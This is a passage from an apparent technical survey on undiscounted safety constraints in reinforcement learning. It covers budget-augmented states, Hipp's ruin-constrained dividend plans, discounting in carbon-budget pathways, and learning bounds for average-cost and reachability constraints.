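Many limits concern repeated damage that the agent can observe, such as scrapes or time spent in a danger zone, so the agent can subtract each loss from a budget as it occurs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) requires that total undiscounted damage stay within a fixed number of units with probability one. In the paper's example, going left earns reward and does one unit of damage, while going right ends the task. With a budget of five, the best policy goes left five times and then right. A stationary policy has to go right at once, because if it had any chance of going left, it could do so more than five times.

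Castellano and colleagues prove that adding the remaining budget to the state solves the problem, since no other information about the past can improve the result. A budget of five makes the state space six times as large. They also calculate the smallest budget that each action requires, assuming the worst possible outcomes and the best later choices. The agent may take an action only if it has at least that much left. The calculation requires knowing which outcomes are possible, but not how likely each one is.

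Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply the idea to continuous costs and neural networks. If z is the remaining budget and l the cost of the current step, the update is

z′ = (z − l)/γ_c

When the safety discount factor γ_c is below 1, the remaining safety budget grows after each harmless step, which allows the agent to take more risk later. The experiments used γ_c = 1. Once the budget falls below zero, the agent receives a large penalty at every step. The method changes only the environment, so designers can use it with most existing learning algorithms.

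On a pendulum task, three algorithms with this change kept within the budget in every test run, while the standard methods, which limit average cost, exceeded it in some. The budget variable mattered most on a harder task with two linked pendulums, where the policy without it left much of the budget unused and performed far worse. Removing the variable made little difference on the single pendulum. Those runs began in nearly the same position and had used similar amounts of the budget by any given time, so the elapsed time indicated the remaining budget almost as well as the variable did.

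In a more complex navigation task, a few runs still exceeded the safety limit, and average performance was lower than that of the standard methods, apparently because the policy prioritized safety over the task in a few runs. Each further constraint adds a dimension to the state, and the method doesn't prevent violations during training. The penalty also needs tuning. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but they became more common again at 10,000 and above, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

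An agent with a limit on average cost can need the same memory. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, a second 2022 paper by Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, gives the example of a robot with two routes through a hazardous area that cross in the middle. Either route is within the budget, but a robot that switches routes at the crossing can exceed the budget. Unless its state includes the budget, the robot can't tell which route it took to the crossing.

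A budget for observed harm doesn't work directly for catastrophe, because as long as the machine is running, it has had no wreck and still has its full budget, however many risks it has taken. The designer has to deduct an amount for the hazard h of each step instead. Since the chances of surviving each step multiply, a suitable deduction is −ln(1 − h) per step, from a total budget of −ln(1 − ε). For the machine, the budget is 0.01005 and a fast step uses 0.0010005, which again allows ten fast steps. If every possible run stays within this budget, the lifetime risk is at most ε. Unlike a budget for scrapes, this one is only as reliable as the estimate of h.

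### Limits after every history

A carried allowance keeps the lifetime risk within the limit on average, but it lets the controller concentrate that risk in unlikely cases, as with the rush order and the lottery winner. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, rule this out by limiting the expected future cost after every history the agent might reach, with a limit that can vary by state. In their view, a robot that enters a narrow passage near people should be acceptably safe from that point on, whatever its average risk was when it set out. With a cap of 1% on the risk ahead, the controller couldn't reserve a 9% risk for a rush order.

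A stationary policy can again earn less reward than one that depends on the starting state. In Gan and Mandal's example, the process starts in one of two states with equal probability and then moves to a shared third state, where one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 from one starting state and 1 from the other. A stationary policy must never take the action, because the process might have started in the state with the zero limit. A policy that depends on the starting state can take the action whenever the limit is 1, which is half the time.

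Finding even an approximately best stationary policy for such problems is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. The problem is easier if the agent can use memory. An algorithm can then compute, for each state, the set of all achievable pairs of future reward and future cost. The agent aims for one of these pairs and needs to remember only its current target. At each step, it chooses an action and a new target pair for every possible next state, so that the total expected reward and cost match the current target.

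The algorithm needs more computation than one might expect from its memory requirement. It approximates the sets on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of separate costs and quickly as the discount factor approaches 1. For a tolerance of 0.01 in both reward and cost, the theoretical grid has about 1.6 billion points per state at γ = 0.9 and 16 trillion at γ = 0.99. Gan and Mandal's practical version avoids checking every point, and solved an example with four states and five actions in 37 rounds. But the method uses one discount factor below 1 for both reward and cost, so it doesn't cover an undiscounted limit on catastrophe.

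Capping the machine's future risk at 1% doesn't reduce its reward. Under the original plan, that risk starts just under 1% and falls with each fast step, so the plan already meets the cap after every history. But a controller can still exceed its risk allowance if it solves the whole problem again after ten steps. The running state still has a cap of 1%, and the new solution is again ten fast steps followed by safe work. Each solution satisfies all its own constraints. To stay within the allowance, the controller has to keep the target left by the original plan, which after ten fast steps is a future reward of 100 and no further risk.

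All of these repairs depend on whether the limit applies to a plan or to the agent's behaviour, including any later changes of plan. Replanning can't overspend a limit on behaviour, because the risk from future plans counts towards it. To check such a limit, the designer has to test the controller with its planning routine running. Simulating the machine's first plan over 1,000 steps gives a risk of just under 1%, while simulating the controller that replans every ten steps gives 63%.

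## Two problems where the effect has been computed: dividends and carbon budgets

Actuaries and climate economists have each solved a problem that combines discounted money with an undiscounted limit. In the actuaries' problem, an insurer maximises its discounted dividends while keeping the probability of ever going bankrupt under a cap. In the economists' problem, the world cuts its carbon emissions at the lowest discounted cost while keeping total emissions within a budget.

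### Dividends and certain ruin

Bruno de Finetti posed the dividend problem in 1957. Premiums raise an insurer's surplus and claims lower it, and the insurer is ruined when the surplus falls below zero. De Finetti proved that the insurer maximises expected discounted dividends by choosing a fixed barrier and paying out everything above it. Hipp (2020) points out in *Optimal Dividend Payment in De Finetti Models* that such an insurer is certain to be ruined. Its surplus can never grow past the barrier, so a long enough run of claims will eventually exhaust it.

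Hipp (2018) works through a small example in *Company Value with Ruin Constraint in a Discrete Model*. The surplus starts at 4. In each period it rises by 1 with probability 0.7 and falls by 1 with probability 0.3, and the discount factor is 1/1.03. The best barrier is also 4, and it gives the company a value of 13.10.

This policy does guard against early ruin. An insurer that kept no reserve would pay out its capital of 4 at once and be worth only 6.12. With the barrier at 4, ruin is still certain, but it takes about 286 periods on average, and a payment that far off is worth about 0.0002 of the same payment today. Averaged over all possible ruin dates, the discounted risk is only 9.1%.

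Hipp instead caps the true probability of ruin at 20%. An insurer that starts with a surplus of 4 and never pays a dividend has only a 1.4% risk of ruin, so the cap leaves room for payouts. But no fixed barrier can satisfy the cap. Hipp (2018) makes the same point about continuous time in *Company Value with Ruin Constraint in Lundberg Models*. Ruin is certain unless the surplus after dividends can grow without bound. The hazard then shrinks as the surplus grows, and its sum can stay finite.

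### The running allowance

The insurer stays under the cap by carrying an allowance forward, as the factory machine's controller does. Hipp calls this allowance the running allowed ruin probability, and it rises or falls depending on the insurer's luck.

An insurer that pays no dividends survives from surplus s with probability

f(s) = 1 − (3/7)^(s+1)

Between payouts, the required probability of survival changes in proportion to f. It starts at 80%. If the surplus rises from 4 to 5, the required probability becomes 0.8 × f(5)/f(4), or 80.7%, so the allowance falls from 20% to 19.3%. If the surplus drops to 3, the allowance rises to 21.6%. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the two new allowances average exactly 20%.

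The allowance must be a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value, because the probability of ruin before an event is the average of the probabilities after each possible outcome. In the long run, the allowance goes to 100% in the fifth of cases that end in ruin and approaches zero in the rest.

A dividend lowers the surplus but leaves the allowance unchanged. If the insurer's surplus rises from 4 to 5 and it pays out 1, the surplus is back at 4, but the allowance is 19.3% instead of 20%. After thirteen such payouts, the allowance at the same surplus is 10.8%. The insurer then has to build a larger reserve before it pays again.

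Hipp's 2020 paper gives a plan that follows this pattern. The insurer makes 13 payouts with the barrier at 4, then 19 at 5, 13 at 6, and 11 to 13 at each of the next levels. The table, calculated with the paper's survival formula, shows how much of the 20% has been used by the end of each stage.

| Barrier | Payouts of 1 | Probability of ruin by the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 10.3% |
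| 5 | 19 | 16.8% |
| 6 | 13 | 18.8% |
| 7 | 11 | 19.5% |
| 8 and above | 11 to 13 at most levels | 20.0% |

The first 32 payouts take about 80 periods and use more than four fifths of the lifetime allowance. Like the factory machine, the insurer takes its risk early, but it can't simply stop taking risks afterwards. Every later dividend adds some risk, so the insurer has to make each one safer than the last.

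The barrier rises at this pace because the weight on ruin, relative to a dividend, grows by 3% per period. One more unit of reserve multiplies the chance of ruin by 3/7. The weight takes about 29 periods to grow by a factor of 7/3, so the barrier should rise by one unit roughly every 29 periods. Over that time the surplus gains between 11 and 12 units on average. One unit goes into the reserve and the owners receive the rest, which is close to the number of payouts in Hipp's plan.

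### What the cap costs

The plan in the table is worth 12.818. A variant in which the insurer keeps paying dividends at each barrier until the next claim arrives is worth 12.823. The owners give up about 2% of the company's value to cut the probability of ruin from 100% to 20%.

Hipp's first paper gave a higher value, 12.91, for a plan whose barriers rise from 4 to 24. He withdrew that figure in 2020 because the plan's probability of ruin, about 27% by the later paper's survival formula, exceeds the cap.

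Hipp calls the constraint "rather cheap". It is cheap because the insurer can prevent most late ruins by holding back a few payments, many of them far in the future, and discounting gives both the payments and the ruins little weight. An owner who considers only discounted dividends is therefore almost indifferent between a company that will certainly fail and one that will probably last forever. A regulator can impose the constraint at little cost to the owners, but they have hardly any reason to adopt it themselves.

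The cap substantially reduces the value of dividends when the insurer starts with little surplus. From a surplus of 1, the probability of ruin is 18.4% even if the insurer never pays a dividend, so a 20% cap leaves very little room for paying them. The next table compares Hipp's best values under that cap with the uncapped values, which follow from de Finetti's formula.

| Interest rate per period | Value without a cap | Value with a 20% cap | Loss |
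|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.93 | 12.72 | 9% |
| 3% | 9.23 | 7.80 | 16% |
| 5% | 5.68 | 4.06 | 28% |
| 7% | 4.33 | 2.59 | 40% |

The loss grows with the interest rate because the insurer has to build up a reserve before paying dividends, and a higher rate reduces the value of delayed dividends more. At a 3% interest rate, tightening the cap to 18.5% lowers the value further, to 6.38.

### Why discounting only one side makes the problem hard

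Hipp says his problem is difficult because only the dividends are discounted. With equal discount rates, the insurer could plan using the surplus alone, but Hipp's planning equation also has to include the allowance and divide it at every step between the case where the surplus rises and the case where it falls. His 2018 program covers 301 levels of surplus and 100,000 levels of allowance, about 30 million combinations, and repeats the calculation hundreds of times.

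Putting a penalty on ruin makes the calculation much smaller. The insurer then needs to know only its surplus and the date, which gives about 600,000 combinations in Hipp's program, and one backward pass solves the problem for each penalty. But he couldn't find a penalty that gives a ruin probability of exactly 20%. Under the best plan, the probability is 20.15% at a penalty of 2.93 and 19.98% at 2.94. He calls this a Lagrange gap and notes that such gaps always exist in models of this type.

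The gap appears because the surplus and the dividends are whole numbers, so the risk jumps as the price changes. The strong duality that Cordiano and colleagues proved avoids such gaps by allowing a random choice between two plans. The insurer could pick the safer plan with probability 0.89 and the riskier one with probability 0.11, which would make its overall risk exactly 20%.

Hernández and Junca (2018), in *Optimal dividend payments under a time of ruin constraint*, prove that there is no duality gap in a continuous model with exponentially distributed claim sizes. A small change in the Lagrange multiplier moves the barrier by a small amount, so the insurer can meet its limit exactly without randomising. But they discount the dividends and the constraint at the same rate. Because the constraint is on the discounted time until ruin, an insurer can satisfy it with a fixed barrier even though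 ruin is certain eventually.

Hipp's date-based plans raise a question about his other results, because at a price of 2.94 the plan is within the cap and is worth 12.845, more than the 12.823 of the best plan that counts payouts. This ordering is expected in theory, because once ruin has a price, the best plan depends only on the surplus and the date. The exact figure is less certain, since Hipp reports almost the same value at both prices when the riskier plan should be worth about 0.005 more. That discrepancy is much smaller than the 0.022 difference between the two kinds of plan.

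### A management that can't bind its successors

All these plans assume that later managers will keep to them. A new manager with a surplus of 4 and a fresh 20% cap would start again with the barrier at 4. Strini and Thonhauser (2022), in *Time-inconsistent view on a dividend problem with penalty*, apply Strotz's remedy by looking for a policy that later managers will follow, which they call an equilibrium. Christensen and Lindensjö (2019), in *Moment constrained optimal dividends*, find the same inconsistency even with a single discount rate when the limit starts afresh at each date.

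In Strini and Thonhauser's model the surplus changes continuously, and the company can pay dividends only up to a maximum rate. Dividends and the penalty for ruin have separate discount rates. The equilibrium policy is to pay nothing while the surplus is below a threshold and to pay at the maximum rate above it. Unlike the barriers in Hipp's plan, this threshold never rises.

When the penalty is undiscounted, the result depends on the maximum payout rate. In the example, the company earns 2 per unit of time on average. If it can pay out up to 4, any fixed threshold keeps its surplus from growing without limit, so ruin is certain. The equilibrium threshold is then about 1.98, the same as with no penalty, however large the penalty is. Each manager expects later managers to ruin the company anyway, so caution today would only postpone the ruin, which doesn't reduce an undiscounted penalty.

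A discounted penalty does affect this company, because the penalty is smaller the later ruin occurs. So the usual advice not to discount later harm can backfire when nobody can commit to a plan. Strini and Thonhauser acknowledge that a management able to commit could do better by keeping the probability of ruin below one.

If the maximum payout rate is 1.9, slightly below average earnings, the surplus can grow without bound and the penalty has an effect. Without a penalty, Strini and Thonhauser's formulas give a threshold of 1.50 and a ruin probability of 4.7% for a company that starts there. A penalty of 50, more than twice what all future dividends could be worth, raises the threshold only to 1.88. Strini and Thonhauser take such small changes as a sign that the penalty is a weak deterrent. But the ruin probability changes proportionally more than the threshold, falling to 1.1% for a company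 that starts at the new threshold.

The managers can choose the penalty so that the policy meets a given cap, but only for one starting surplus. To keep using the policy later, they have to update the cap as the surplus changes. The updated cap is a martingale, like Hipp's running allowance.

### Carbon budgets

A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide the world can emit while keeping warming below a chosen level. A tonne uses the same amount of the budget whenever it is emitted, so the limit is undiscounted. But the models used to plan emission cuts discount their financial cost, typically at 5% to 6% a year. *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues, 2019) measures how much the choice of rate matters.

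The logic comes from Harold Hotelling's 1931 theory of exhaustible resources. Suppose that avoiding one more tonne costs $100 today and would cost $150 in 20 years. At 5% interest, $150 in 20 years is worth about $57 now, so it is cheaper to emit the tonne today and avoid one later. Planners can keep making such swaps until the discounted cost of the last tonne avoided is the same at every date. The carbon price, which equals that cost, must therefore grow at the discount rate:

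p(t) = p_0 e^(rt)

It is the same rising price that the insurer faces. A higher r means a lower price today and a steeper climb.

Suppose, for example, that emissions would otherwise stay at 40 billion tonnes a year for 83 years, the budget is 1,000 billion tonnes, and the cost of avoiding one more tonne rises with the square of the share of emissions already avoided. At a 2% discount rate, the cheapest plan cuts emissions by 45% at the start and 103% at the end. At 5%, it cuts them by only 21% at the start and 166% at the end. A cut of more than 100% means that the world removes more carbon from the air than it emits.

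With a 5% discount rate, the plan exceeds the carbon budget by about 240 billion tonnes before removals bring the total back down. This excess, called overshoot, almost disappears at 2%.

Emmerling and colleagues then ran WITCH, a detailed model of the world economy and its energy system, with eight discount rates, seven budgets and three assumptions about carbon removal. The table gives their results for a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes when two removal methods are available. One burns plants for power and stores the carbon they release, and the other captures carbon dioxide directly from the air.

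| Result | 5% discount rate | 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price today, per tonne | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne | $1,093 | $289 |
| Overshoot, as a share of the budget | 46% | 16% |
| Year of net-zero emissions | 2072 | 2079 |

Lowering the discount rate from 5% to 2% avoids about 300 billion tonnes of net removal. It also delays the year of net zero, because deeper early cuts leave more of the budget for later decades, so emissions can fall more gradually. A country's net-zero date alone is therefore a weak guide to how much its plan leaves to later generations.

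The discount rate also affects how the costs are divided between generations. At 5%, people in 2080–2110 give up a share of income about four times as large as people in 2020–2050. The shares are roughly equal at 2% to 3%, the range recommended by Emmerling and colleagues. They add that these plans usually leave out the damage from climate change, most of which will also fall on later generations.

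The effect depends heavily on whether carbon removal is possible. With both removal methods available, each extra percentage point on the discount rate adds 11.7 percentage points of overshoot. With only the plant-based method it adds 5.7, and with neither it adds 1.6. Discounting gives planners a reason to emit early in every case, but they can go far over the budget and later return to it only if removal is possible.

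### Limiting the peak

A planner can rule out overshoot by applying the carbon budget at every date instead of only in 2100. *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal* (Rogelj et al., 2019) similarly argues that scenarios should cap peak warming instead of setting targets for 2100, which encourage late action followed by carbon removal. *Cost and attainability of meeting stringent climate targets without overshoot* (Riahi et al., 2021) finds that limiting overshoot requires more near-term investment but brings long-run economic gains.

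In the simple case above, a cap on the peak removes the overshoot but leaves most of the delay. At a 5% discount rate, the first year's cut rises from 21% to 25%, the initial carbon price goes up by about half, and net zero comes after 55 years instead of 63. The plan still starts far more slowly than the 2% plan, whose initial cut of 45% barely changes. Anyone who objects to leaving most of the work to later generations therefore has to change the discount rate, not just the limit.

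### Limits that can and can't be repaid

Discounting leads both the insurer and the climate planner to use up their limits early, so the insurer takes risks sooner and the planner postpones safety. The main difference is whether each can exceed its limit and later return within it.

By the end of the 32nd payout in Hipp's plan, the insurer has been ruined in 16.8% of possible histories. Nothing it does in the remaining histories can lower that figure, so its lifetime risk of ruin is at least 16.8%. In formal terms, the cost of a catastrophe is never negative, so the total can't fall.

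Removing a tonne of carbon, by contrast, subtracts a tonne from the total counted against the budget. The planner can therefore emit 1,460 billion tonnes on a budget of 1,000 billion and still meet the target in 2100. But the plan then depends on people in the second half of the century paying for the removal, at prices that approach $1,100 a tonne. If they stop at net zero instead, the world exceeds its budget by 46% under the 5% plan and by 16% under the 2% plan. An insurer that has taken its risk early only needs its successors to avoid taking more.

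Whether exceeding a limit can be undone depends on the system, and it may change. Some versions of the dividend problem let the owners put money back into the company when its surplus runs out. A shortfall then becomes a debt instead of ending the business, and the owners can avoid ruin as long as they are willing to pay. The climate, by contrast, may be less reversible than the models assume. If a temporary excess of carbon melts an ice sheet, removing the carbon later won't restore it in time to help the people living below the new sea level. A designer who expects such harm should count it separately from the carbon, as harm that later removal can't cancel.

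## Learning with undiscounted constraints

Hipp's insurer knows that its surplus rises with probability 0.7 in each period, so it can calculate its chance of ruin exactly. A learning agent has to estimate such probabilities from experience. Even if it plans perfectly, it can break a limit because an estimate is wrong.

The designer can limit either the agent's long-run average cost or its probability of ever failing. Limiting average cost suits recurring harm, such as the time a machine spends under repair. As long as no mistake is permanent, agents can learn to meet such a limit, and theorists know roughly how fast. Limiting the probability of ever failing suits catastrophes, but in general no fixed amount of data is enough to learn that probability unless the agent knows something about the system in advance.

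### Long-run averages as a linear programme

Suppose the factory can repair a broken machine in one step, during which the machine earns nothing. Safe work earns 1 per step and never breaks the machine, while fast work earns 2 and breaks it with probability 0.1. The designer wants the machine under repair for at most 5% of steps in the long run.

If the probabilities are known, this is a linear programme, which means maximising a weighted sum of unknown quantities under linear conditions. Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, take as the unknowns ν(s, a), the long-run share of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a. With a limit d on average cost, the problem is:

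maximise Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

- Σ ν(s, a) = 1, with no share below zero
- Σ_a ν(s′, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) ν(s, a) for every state s′
- Σ ν(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d

The second condition makes the time the agent spends in each state match the rate at which it arrives there. The solution gives the best policy, in which the agent in state s takes action a with probability ν(s, a) divided by the total share of time in s.

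The machine spends a tenth as many steps under repair as it does working fast, so the 5% limit on repair allows fast work on at most half of all steps. The best solution is 50% fast work, 45% safe work and 5% repair, which earns 1.45 per step. Whenever the machine is running, the controller chooses fast work with probability 0.5/0.95, or about 53%. Always working fast would earn 1.82 per step but put the machine under repair 9.1% of the time.

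An agent that doesn't know the probabilities can estimate them by counting. In one algorithm that Aggarwal and his co-authors describe, the agent keeps a range of plausible probabilities around its estimates and solves the linear programme for the most favourable values in that range. This optimism leads it to try actions it knows little about. The agent also tightens the limit by a margin that shrinks as data accumulate, and it replans whenever the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled.

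### Discounted cost can hide average cost

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) notes that a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the same bound on average cost. Discounting gives most of the weight to the early steps, so the discounted cost depends on where the system starts.

Suppose a machine breaks with probability 0.001 per step, and a repair crew finishes with probability 0.001 per step. In the long run, the machine spends half its time under repair. But if it starts in working order, its discounted cost is only 8.3% when γ_c is 0.99 and the discount weights are scaled to add up to 1, so it would satisfy a 10% limit on discounted cost.

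Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, show that the gap is at most (1 − γ)H, where H, the bias span, measures how much the starting state can change total future cost. Starting broken instead of running adds 500 steps of repair, so H is 500. At γ_c = 0.9999 the gap is at most five percentage points, and the discounted cost is 47.6%. A designer can therefore use discounting to approximate an average, but needs to know how slowly the effect of the starting state fades.

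### When no stationary policy is best

*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) gives a two-state example in which no stationary policy is best. The states could be a factory, where a robot earns 1 for each step of work, and a reservoir, which it must guard for at least half its steps. Moving between them takes a step that counts as neither work nor guarding.

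A stationary policy can't count how long the robot has stayed, so it has to leave each site at random. If the robot leaves the reservoir with probability ε and the factory with probability ε/(1 − 2ε), it guards exactly half the time and earns

1/2 − ε/(1 − ε)

per step. That is 0.389 at ε = 0.1 and 0.499 at ε = 0.001. Rarer moves always earn more, but at ε = 0 a robot that starts at the reservoir never leaves and earns nothing. Earnings can approach 0.5 without reaching it.

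A robot with memory can reach 0.5 by making each stay a little longer than the last. A robot can also reach 0.5 by tossing a coin once at the start, then guarding forever on heads and working forever on tails. Wei, Li and Yang allow this kind of mixture, in which the agent draws one policy at the beginning and never changes it. The limit then holds on average over many robots, but half of them never return to the reservoir, so the mixture is a poor solution when a safety limit should hold in each run.

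The difficulty arises because some policies can trap the robot at either site. Theorists classify systems by how far this can happen:

- In an ergodic system, the agent keeps returning to every state whatever stationary policy it follows, and not in a fixed cycle.
- In a unichain system, every deterministic stationary policy leads to a single set of states that the agent then keeps revisiting.
- In a weakly communicating system, some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good.

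The robot's world is weakly communicating but not unichain, since a policy of always staying put has two possible final sites.

### Regret and cumulative violation

Two running totals measure how well an agent learns. Regret is the reward it has missed compared with the best policy that meets the limit, and cumulative violation is the cost it has incurred above the limit:

Regret(T) = Σ (J* − r_t)

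Violation(T) = Σ (c_t − d)

where J* is the best policy's average reward and both sums run over the first T steps. If both totals grow more slowly than T, the average shortfall per step goes to zero. The table shows what different growth rates would mean after a million steps, with all constants set to 1.

| Growth rate | Total after a million steps | Average per step |
|---|---|---|
| T^(3/4) | 31,600 | 0.032 |
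| T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| √T | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The constants in these bounds are often large. Yu, Bae and Lee prove a bound that includes the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is 500 for a system with ten states and five actions. Even without its other factors, this bound guarantees an average below 0.01 only after 2.5 billion steps.

Cumulative violation also lets good periods offset bad ones. An agent that stays well below the limit for 1,000 steps can exceed it by the same amount for the next 1,000 and end with a total of zero. Aggarwal and colleagues present algorithms with √T regret and zero violation in ergodic systems, but the violation is zero in this final total, not necessarily at every step.

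These guarantees don't cover permanent wrecks. In an ergodic system, the agent can always return to an earlier state. The original factory machine isn't even weakly communicating, because safe work keeps it running forever and no policy leads back from the wreck. Aggarwal and colleagues describe weakly communicating systems as the largest class in which one can hope for guarantees in every case. Outside that class, an agent that can't restart may only be able to discover that an action is fatal by trying it.

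### Learning from a simulator

Wei, Li and Yang assume that the learner has a simulator and can sample the result of any action in any state without limit, so a simulated wreck doesn't end the learning. Their method also covers systems where wrecks are permanent. If each step spent wrecked has a cost of 1, average cost again equals lifetime risk, so the method can handle a limit on lifetime risk when reward is also a long-run average.

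The number of samples grows roughly as

SA(B + H)/ε²

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the permitted error in both reward and cost. B is the longest time that any deterministic stationary policy takes, on average, to reach the states it will keep revisiting. For a machine with two states, two actions and a hazard of 0.001 for fast work, B and H are both about 1,000. An error of 0.01 then requires about 80 million samples, leaving aside constants and logarithms.

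Meeting the limit exactly takes more samples. The algorithm must use a slightly tighter limit so that estimation errors don't take it over the real one. Tightening the limit by Δ can reduce reward by about Δ/ζ, where ζ is the margin by which the safest policy meets the limit. To keep the loss near ε, the algorithm can tighten the limit by only about εζ, and it must estimate the constrained quantity to the same accuracy. This multiplies the required number of samples by a further factor of 1/ζ². If the limit is 5% and the safest policy carries no risk, ζ is 0.05 and the total rises to 32 billion samples. If the limit is zero, there is no margin, so the formula gives no finite number.

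Wei and his co-authors prove that these rates are close to the best possible for algorithms that sample every state and action equally often. Their upper bounds also require a technical condition on the variance of future rewards and costs. The calculation still uses a discount factor, but one matched to B and H. For the machine, with an error of 0.01 and small violations allowed, the effective horizon is 3.2 million steps.

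### From T^(2/3) to √T

An agent that learns without a simulator breaks real limits while it learns. In May 2026, Yu, Baek and Lee reduced the best bound for a practical algorithm in large, weakly communicating systems from T^(3/4) to T^(2/3). Their result relies on strong duality, which allows a penalty in the objective to replace the limit.

The robot example shows why duality was in doubt. The linear programme includes the solution in which the robot spends half its time at each site and never travels, but no stationary policy produces those shares. Yu, Baek and Lee prove that such gaps occur only on the boundary of the set of possible shares, and never at its corners. Stationary policies can therefore come arbitrarily close to any missing point. For any fixed penalty weight on cost, some corner is optimal, so restricting the penalised problem to stationary policies does not lower its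 best value either.

The algorithm divides the T steps into episodes of H_e steps, plans each episode with a penalty λ on cost, and then adjusts λ according to the violation it observed. Treating an endless task as a series of episodes adds a roughly constant loss per episode, or T/H_e in total. Adjusting λ adds a loss of about √(H_e T). Longer episodes reduce the first loss but increase the second. The two are equal when H_e is T^(1/3), and each is then T^(2/3). For a million steps, this gives 10,000 episodes of 100 steps.

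In September 2026, Yu, Bae and Lee reached √T for systems small enough to list in a table, by replacing the changing price with a fixed rule. Their agent adds its cumulative violation z to the state, much as Sauté RL adds a remaining budget. The designer chooses a penalty function Φ(z), which is zero while z is at or below zero, curves upwards until z reaches √T, and then rises in a straight line. At each step the agent receives

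r − (Φ(z′) − Φ(z))

where z′ is the new total. Over the whole run the changes in Φ add up to its final value, so the agent maximises total reward minus a penalty on the final violation. The slope of Φ acts as the price of cost. It is zero while the agent is within its limit and increases as the violation grows. Since the agent knows the cost of each action, it can predict how z will change and has nothing extra to learn.

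Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on √T for regret and violation together. But the agent needs to know the margin ζ and the bias spans of the best policy in advance. The theorem also assumes that a best stationary policy exists, so it doesn't cover the robot guarding the reservoir. The algorithm is efficient in that it runs in polynomial time, but its running time grows as T^(5/2), which is 10^15 for a million steps before counting states and actions. Achieving the same rate efficiently in the larger systems that the May paper covers remains an open problem.

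Yu, Bae and Lee tested the method on a small chain of states, with ten runs of 32,000 steps. The method's regret and violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps. One older algorithm had the lowest regret, which was negative because it earned more than the best policy that stays within the limit, but its violation grew in proportion to the number of steps.

### Average costs with neural networks

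*ACPO* (2023) presents Average-Constrained Policy Optimization, a method for tasks that need neural networks. Agnihotri developed it with Rahul Jain and Haipeng Luo. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), Agnihotri calls it the first practical deep-learning method for constraints on average cost.

ACPO is one of a family of methods that improve a policy in small steps. Before each step, the algorithm estimates how the change will affect reward and cost, and limits the size of the step using a bound on the estimate's error. The usual bounds assume discounting and become useless as the discount factor approaches 1. Agnihotri replaces them with a bound that depends on how quickly the distribution of states the agent visits settles down. If it settles slowly, even a small change in policy can have a large effect on the long-run average reward and cost.

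In a task where an agent gathers objects while avoiding hazards, ACPO kept average cost almost exactly at the limit. Its average reward was 52.5% higher than that of CPO, an established method for discounted constraints, and 36.1% higher than that of PCPO, a variant of CPO. In two more complex traffic tasks, ACPO earned a higher average reward than both methods but broke the limit more often than in the gathering task. Standard algorithms with an adjustable penalty on average cost performed poorly. These results support using the average criterion for continuing tasks, but ACPO doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within the limit during training, and a one-off catastrophe would not change the average.

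### False solutions for lifetime risk

To learn the probability of ever failing, an agent can use an equation that links each state to the next. Let V(s) be the chance of eventual failure from state s under a fixed policy. It is 1 once failure has happened, and in every other state

V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

If the factory machine, whose wreck is permanent, always works fast with a hazard of 0.001, the equation for its risk is V = 0.001 + 0.999V, and the only solution is V = 1. If it always works safely, the equation is V = V. The true risk is then 0, but 0.3 and 1 are also solutions. An agent that starts with an estimate of 0.3 will therefore never correct it, however long it works safely.

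*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with upper and lower estimates. When two states lead only to each other unless the agent chooses to exit, the lower estimate can stay at 0 and the upper one at 1 forever. An exact calculation can avoid false solutions by starting every estimate at zero, as Cordiano and colleagues do. But with a neural network, random errors may push an estimate above zero, and the equation doesn't correct it.

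The false solutions are linked to the loss of contraction. With a discount factor of 0.99, each round of updates shrinks the largest error by at least 1%. Without discounting, the error still shrinks by 0.1% per round under fast work, because the machine has a 0.1% chance of reaching a known outcome. Under safe work, the machine never reaches one, so the error doesn't shrink.

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, prove this observation for the probability of reaching a target. They assume that no policy can keep the agent forever in states where the outcome is undecided. If they weight each state's error by the expected time until the task ends, the weighted errors shrink even without discounting. If that time is at most 1,000 steps, they shrink by at least about 0.1% per round. Q-learning, a standard method that updates a table of estimates after every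 observed step, then converges to the correct probabilities with probability 1. On standard benchmarks, a version that updates its estimates from the end of each run back to the start needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best previous method.

A machine that can work safely forever violates this assumption. The usual remedy merges any group of states that the agent can stay within forever into a single state. If the group contains no failure, the agent can remain there with zero risk. But a learner can merge the states only if it knows that the agent has no chance of leaving the group by accident. It would take a very long time to distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from zero.

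### Discounted substitutes

Many researchers avoid false solutions by putting a discount factor back into the equation. The simplest substitute is the discounted risk E[γ^τ], where τ is the step at which failure occurs. Discounting makes the updates contract, but it can reverse which of two policies ranks as safer.

Suppose one plan has a 50% chance of failure at step 1,000 and another has a 1% chance at step 1, with no other risk in either. At γ = 0.99, the first plan has a discounted risk of 0.5 × 0.99^1000, or about 0.00002, and the second has a discounted risk of 0.0099. The agent would choose the first plan, which is 50 times as likely to fail, because its discounted risk is about 460 times lower.

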